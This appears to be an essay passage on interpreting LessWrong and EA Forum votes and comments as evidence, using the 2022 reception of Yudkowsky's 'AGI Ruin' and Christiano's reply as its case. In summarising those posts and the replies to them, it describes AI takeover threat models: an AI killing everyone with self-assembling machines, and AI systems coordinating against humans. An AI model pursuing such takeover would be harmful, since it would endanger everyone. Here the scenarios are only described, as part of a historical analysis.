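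Comment volume alone is a poor measure of controversy, since popular posts attract more of every kind of comment. An EA Forum user pointed out that Hacker News, a technology news forum, seems to detect flame wars by comparing a post's comment count with its score. Nobody appears to have tested this method on LessWrong or the EA Forum, and it requires a score from the same site as the comments. The Alignment Forum's copy of *AGI Ruin* shows 147 points and 713 comments, or nearly five comments per point. But the 713 probably include the whole LessWrong thread, because so few people could comment on the Alignment Forum. Using the post's LessWrong score, one of the four highest of 2022, would give a much lower ratio.

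### Who comments and who stays silent

About a third of the people who logged in to the EA Forum in the year to September 2023 wrote a comment. In the October 2024 debate poll, commenters' views were on average close to those of all voters. But everyone in that poll was answering the same question, while commenters on an ordinary post each choose what to discuss.

People who agree with a post often have nothing to add beyond an upvote, so comment threads are more critical than readers as a whole. One commenter on Christiano's reply agreed with almost all of it but spent most of the comment on the points they wanted to qualify. A historian who counted critical passages could easily mistake this commenter for an opponent.

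Subjects that need no special knowledge also get more replies. One person who worked on the EA Forum, writing in a personal capacity, gave the example of a complaint about a font. Anyone who read *AGI Ruin* could have an opinion on whether its tone was insulting, but far fewer people could judge whether a theorem about computer programs limits what researchers can learn by inspecting an AI system. A technical argument may therefore get no replies because readers agreed with it or because they couldn't assess it.

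The thread under Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* is unusual because several people explained why they had kept quiet. One commenter had privately listed their disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it appeared, and was pleased two weeks later to find many of them in Christiano's post. Yudkowsky asked why they had kept the list private, and whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did.

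A user called concernedcitizen64 blamed Yudkowsky, arguing that when a community leader writes that other people's attempts to solve the problem are useless, most people conclude they should stop proposing anything. Someone else said they would never post their own questions and criticisms on LessWrong. Another thought people who disagreed with Yudkowsky had to meet a much higher standard than people who agreed with him.

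Others had more ordinary reasons. One had written down many thoughts on alignment over the years but hadn't published them, partly because they saw themselves as still learning. They guessed that the usual reluctance to publish mattered more than fear of disagreeing with someone important, and thought LessWrong was pretty good at welcoming high-quality criticism. Another disagreed with several points on the list but hadn't expected a full reply to be useful.

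Some readers of *AGI Ruin* had objections that they did not post under it in its first two weeks. We can't tell how many objections went unposted, because we have explanations only from the silent readers who later spoke up.

Comment scores also depend on timing, because sorting by score favours early comments. A good comment posted three weeks late might get a tenth of the readers it would have had on the first day. Concernedcitizen64's criticism appeared about nine and a half hours after Christiano's post. By December 2024 it had 205 points, which is more than most LessWrong posts ever get and 23% of the 889 points that Christiano's post had. It was a reply to a reply, and it criticised Yudkowsky's behaviour rather than anything in Christiano's post. Its score therefore doesn't measure opposition to Christiano, even though it was the most popular critical comment.

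Commenters sometimes develop late objections in separate posts. *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* (Noosphere89, 2024) expands a comment on Yudkowsky's list and appeared more than two years after the list. A historian who read only the original thread would miss the expanded version and its reception.

### What *AGI Ruin* argued

*AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky published on 5 June 2022, has a preamble and 43 numbered points. Most of the points fit into one argument, although he called the post "a poorly organized list of individual rants".

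1. A sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone, for example by getting people to make proteins that assemble into tiny machines.
2. Researchers have to align such a system on the first critical try, because a failure at that level would leave nobody to try again.
3. They can't just decide not to build it. Computer chips are everywhere, knowledge of the algorithms spreads, and about two years after the first group could destroy the world, five others could too.
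4. Someone would therefore have to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", something big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. An AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to do this.
5. Researchers can train the AI only in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, and good behaviour there may not carry over to conditions where they are not.

Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle, but that nobody was on course to achieve it in time. He wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. In the last section, he argued that the field of AI safety was making almost no real progress, and that it was a bad sign that he still had to write such a list himself.

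A single karma vote could not show whether a reader accepted the argument about the first critical try but rejected the description of the field, or agreed with both but still expected governments to slow things down.

### The objections to the list

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, questioned the originality of Yudkowsky's list and matched its points with excerpts from earlier writing. One defender agreed that most of it had been published before but saw value in having it all in one short piece. Another examined three of Hubinger's matches and mostly accepted two, but thought the third missed Yudkowsky's point that an AI able to imitate human writing really well would need to think about as well as a human.

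Hubinger also offered five concerns that he thought the list had left out. One relied on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Hubinger concluded that researchers can't rely on inspecting a model's workings to select for a particular kind of behaviour, although they might be able to check for an internal mechanism that guarantees it. Yudkowsky urged him to turn his concerns into a post and keep going for as long as he could, but suggested that his own points were more central.

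In this exchange, Hubinger was adding reasons to think alignment was hard, and his complaint about originality implied that other researchers already knew many of the dangers. A count of critical comments would make the exchange look like opposition.

A second objection came from a commenter who admired Yudkowsky's work in building the field and thought most of the post was good, but considered it counterproductive to insult people who might help or to demand that readers acknowledge he was smarter than they were. Yudkowsky replied that he had spent years being politer, and people had nodded along and gone on with their lives. He expected bluntness to fail too, but wanted to fail in a new way. One reader then reported making different life decisions because of his harsher tone, and another argued that AI safety had achieved too little because its supporters avoided confrontation. The first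 commenter clarified that they weren't asking him to be nice in general, only to avoid criticism that was vague or hard to interpret.

Another commenter challenged the view of AI behind the list, though they said they were not trying to rebut any specific argument in it. They thought humans had become powerful more by accumulating culture and coordinating than through individual intelligence. AI systems would join a world that already had culture and coordination, so their advantage over people would be much smaller than people's advantage over chimpanzees. The commenter expected many specialised AI services, each slightly better than the last, and thought that making them safe would be more like ordinary engineering than like solving one enormous problem.

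Someone replied that if coordination is what matters, AI systems should dominate humans easily, since they could read each other's code, copy themselves and share what they had learned. A third commenter concluded nearly the opposite, that if AI systems gain most of their power by working together, each one can be less capable by the time the group becomes dangerous. The same commenter also doubted that early systems would be able to share their thoughts unless developers made an effort to enable it.

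By this stage, one reader hated "how convincing so many different people are" and wished for a settled view based on facts. That reader could have upvoted everyone involved, and those votes would not have shown that the reader was undecided.

### Christiano's reply and its thread

Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* on 19 June. In the comments, he pointed out that he had started with 19 agreements, including many of the claims most relevant to the problem's urgency, so that nobody would think he was arguing that everything was fine. He put the risk of humanity losing control of the future to AI at about 20%, rather than 99.99%, and the risk of extinction slightly lower. One commenter was relieved because they had expected a figure anywhere from 30% to 90%.

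The two posts therefore disagreed sharply about the probability of disaster but agreed on much else. Many readers responded to them in the same way. One called Christiano's reply a fantastic post and agreed with most of it, but thought it lacked the urgency of Yudkowsky's list, which they guessed did more good than harm. Christiano saw arguments for and against the list's extreme tone. An EA Forum user who shared Christiano's reply there said it stated their own views well but lacked the other post's "rhetorical oomph". *AGI Ruin* also appeared on the EA Forum, so discussion of the two posts was spread over several threads.

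The person with the private list said *AGI Ruin* had made them think alignment was less difficult. They had expected a pessimistic post from Yudkowsky, and were relieved that he had found no new kind of obstacle. If they upvoted the post, their vote raised its score even though reading it had made them less convinced of its conclusion.

They also disputed point 19, where Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew how to use training to make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than about its own inputs. They offered humans as a counterexample, saying that genes somehow produce people who care about real dogs and real friends, and do so millions of times a day. Another commenter accepted that humans show a mind can care about things outside itself, but said that an AI developer needs the AI to care about specific things the developer has chosen, and that nobody had chosen human values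 in that way. The first commenter replied that human values were still fairly predictable, since parents don't worry that their children will grow up to care about door hinges.

Another commenter, who had debated Yudkowsky, doubted that his confidence was justified. They accepted that experts can have sound intuitions they can't fully explain, but expected those intuitions to produce predictions. In their debate, Yudkowsky had seemed confused about why the commenter wanted predictions instead of explanations afterwards, and this had lowered their trust in his intuitions.

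LessWrong launched agreement voting on 24 June, 19 days after Yudkowsky's post and five days after Christiano's. If either thread has agreement scores, a reader would have to check whether the thread was part of the earlier trial or the votes were cast after the launch.

A vote on one central claim might not have helped much. When LessWrong users discussed letting authors name a claim for readers to vote on, one of them gave Yudkowsky's list as an example of how this could mislead. If he had chosen "there is at least a 50% chance of extinction risk from AGI", many people who thought his actual conclusions far too strong would have agreed with it, and the result would have looked like agreement with the whole post.

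### How later writers used the list

By December 2024, GreaterWrong's list of pages linking to *AGI Ruin* had 55 entries with more than 100 points. Six are EA Forum copies of LessWrong posts already on the list, and one is a duplicate. That leaves 47 posts and one comment, by concernedcitizen64.

Christiano's reply has the highest score, and a fundraising appeal for LessWrong has the second highest. The appeal hardly counts as a response to the argument, but many of the others clearly do. In August 2022, a post with 395 points collected the opinions of Google DeepMind's alignment team on the list's arguments. Yudkowsky had used "diamondoid bacteria" as an example of how an AI might kill everyone, and nearly sixteen months later, in September 2023, someone published an investigation of whether such machines were a real threat. Others wrote about his phrase "first critical try" or about whether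 his conclusion depended more on technical claims or on claims about society.

These links are good evidence that the list became a common reference point but poor evidence that people accepted it, since several of the most popular posts that link to it set out disagreements.

In LessWrong's review of 2022, one reviewer of Christiano's post described a continuing debate between two camps: Christiano and most safety researchers in industry, and Yudkowsky and many people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The reviewer thought neither post had settled the question about a year and a half after they appeared.

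### Two very high scores

At least two things could explain why one site gave such high scores to two posts with conflicting views on how likely humanity was to survive. One group of readers may have liked both posts, or two groups may each have voted for their own side.

The scores can't show which happened. If a people upvoted the first post, b upvoted the second and N people could have voted, at least a + b − N people upvoted both. With 1,000 voters and 600 upvotes for each post, the overlap would be at least 200. But about 4,000 people log in to LessWrong in a typical week, and if votes are worth 2 or 3 points on average, 914 points require about 300 to 460 more upvotes than downvotes. Two groups of that size could easily have had no members in common.

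The comments make a complete split unlikely, since many people praised parts of both posts and Christiano's reply began with a long list of agreements. This is my best reading of the evidence, but it would need checking against the voting records, which only the site's administrators can see.

A careful historian could write that both posts were among the four most popular on LessWrong from 2022, and that readers disputed the list's originality, tone and assumptions about AI. They could add that Christiano's much lower estimate of the risk was also received very warmly, and that dozens of popular posts later cited the list. Some readers said at the time that they had kept their objections to themselves, so the historian could report that too.

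Some of the people who welcomed Christiano's objections to Yudkowsky's list had held them since the list was posted. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the order of the posts that LessWrong users as a group believed Yudkowsky for two weeks and then changed their minds. It would also go too far to say that they accepted in June 2022 that AI would almost certainly kill everyone.
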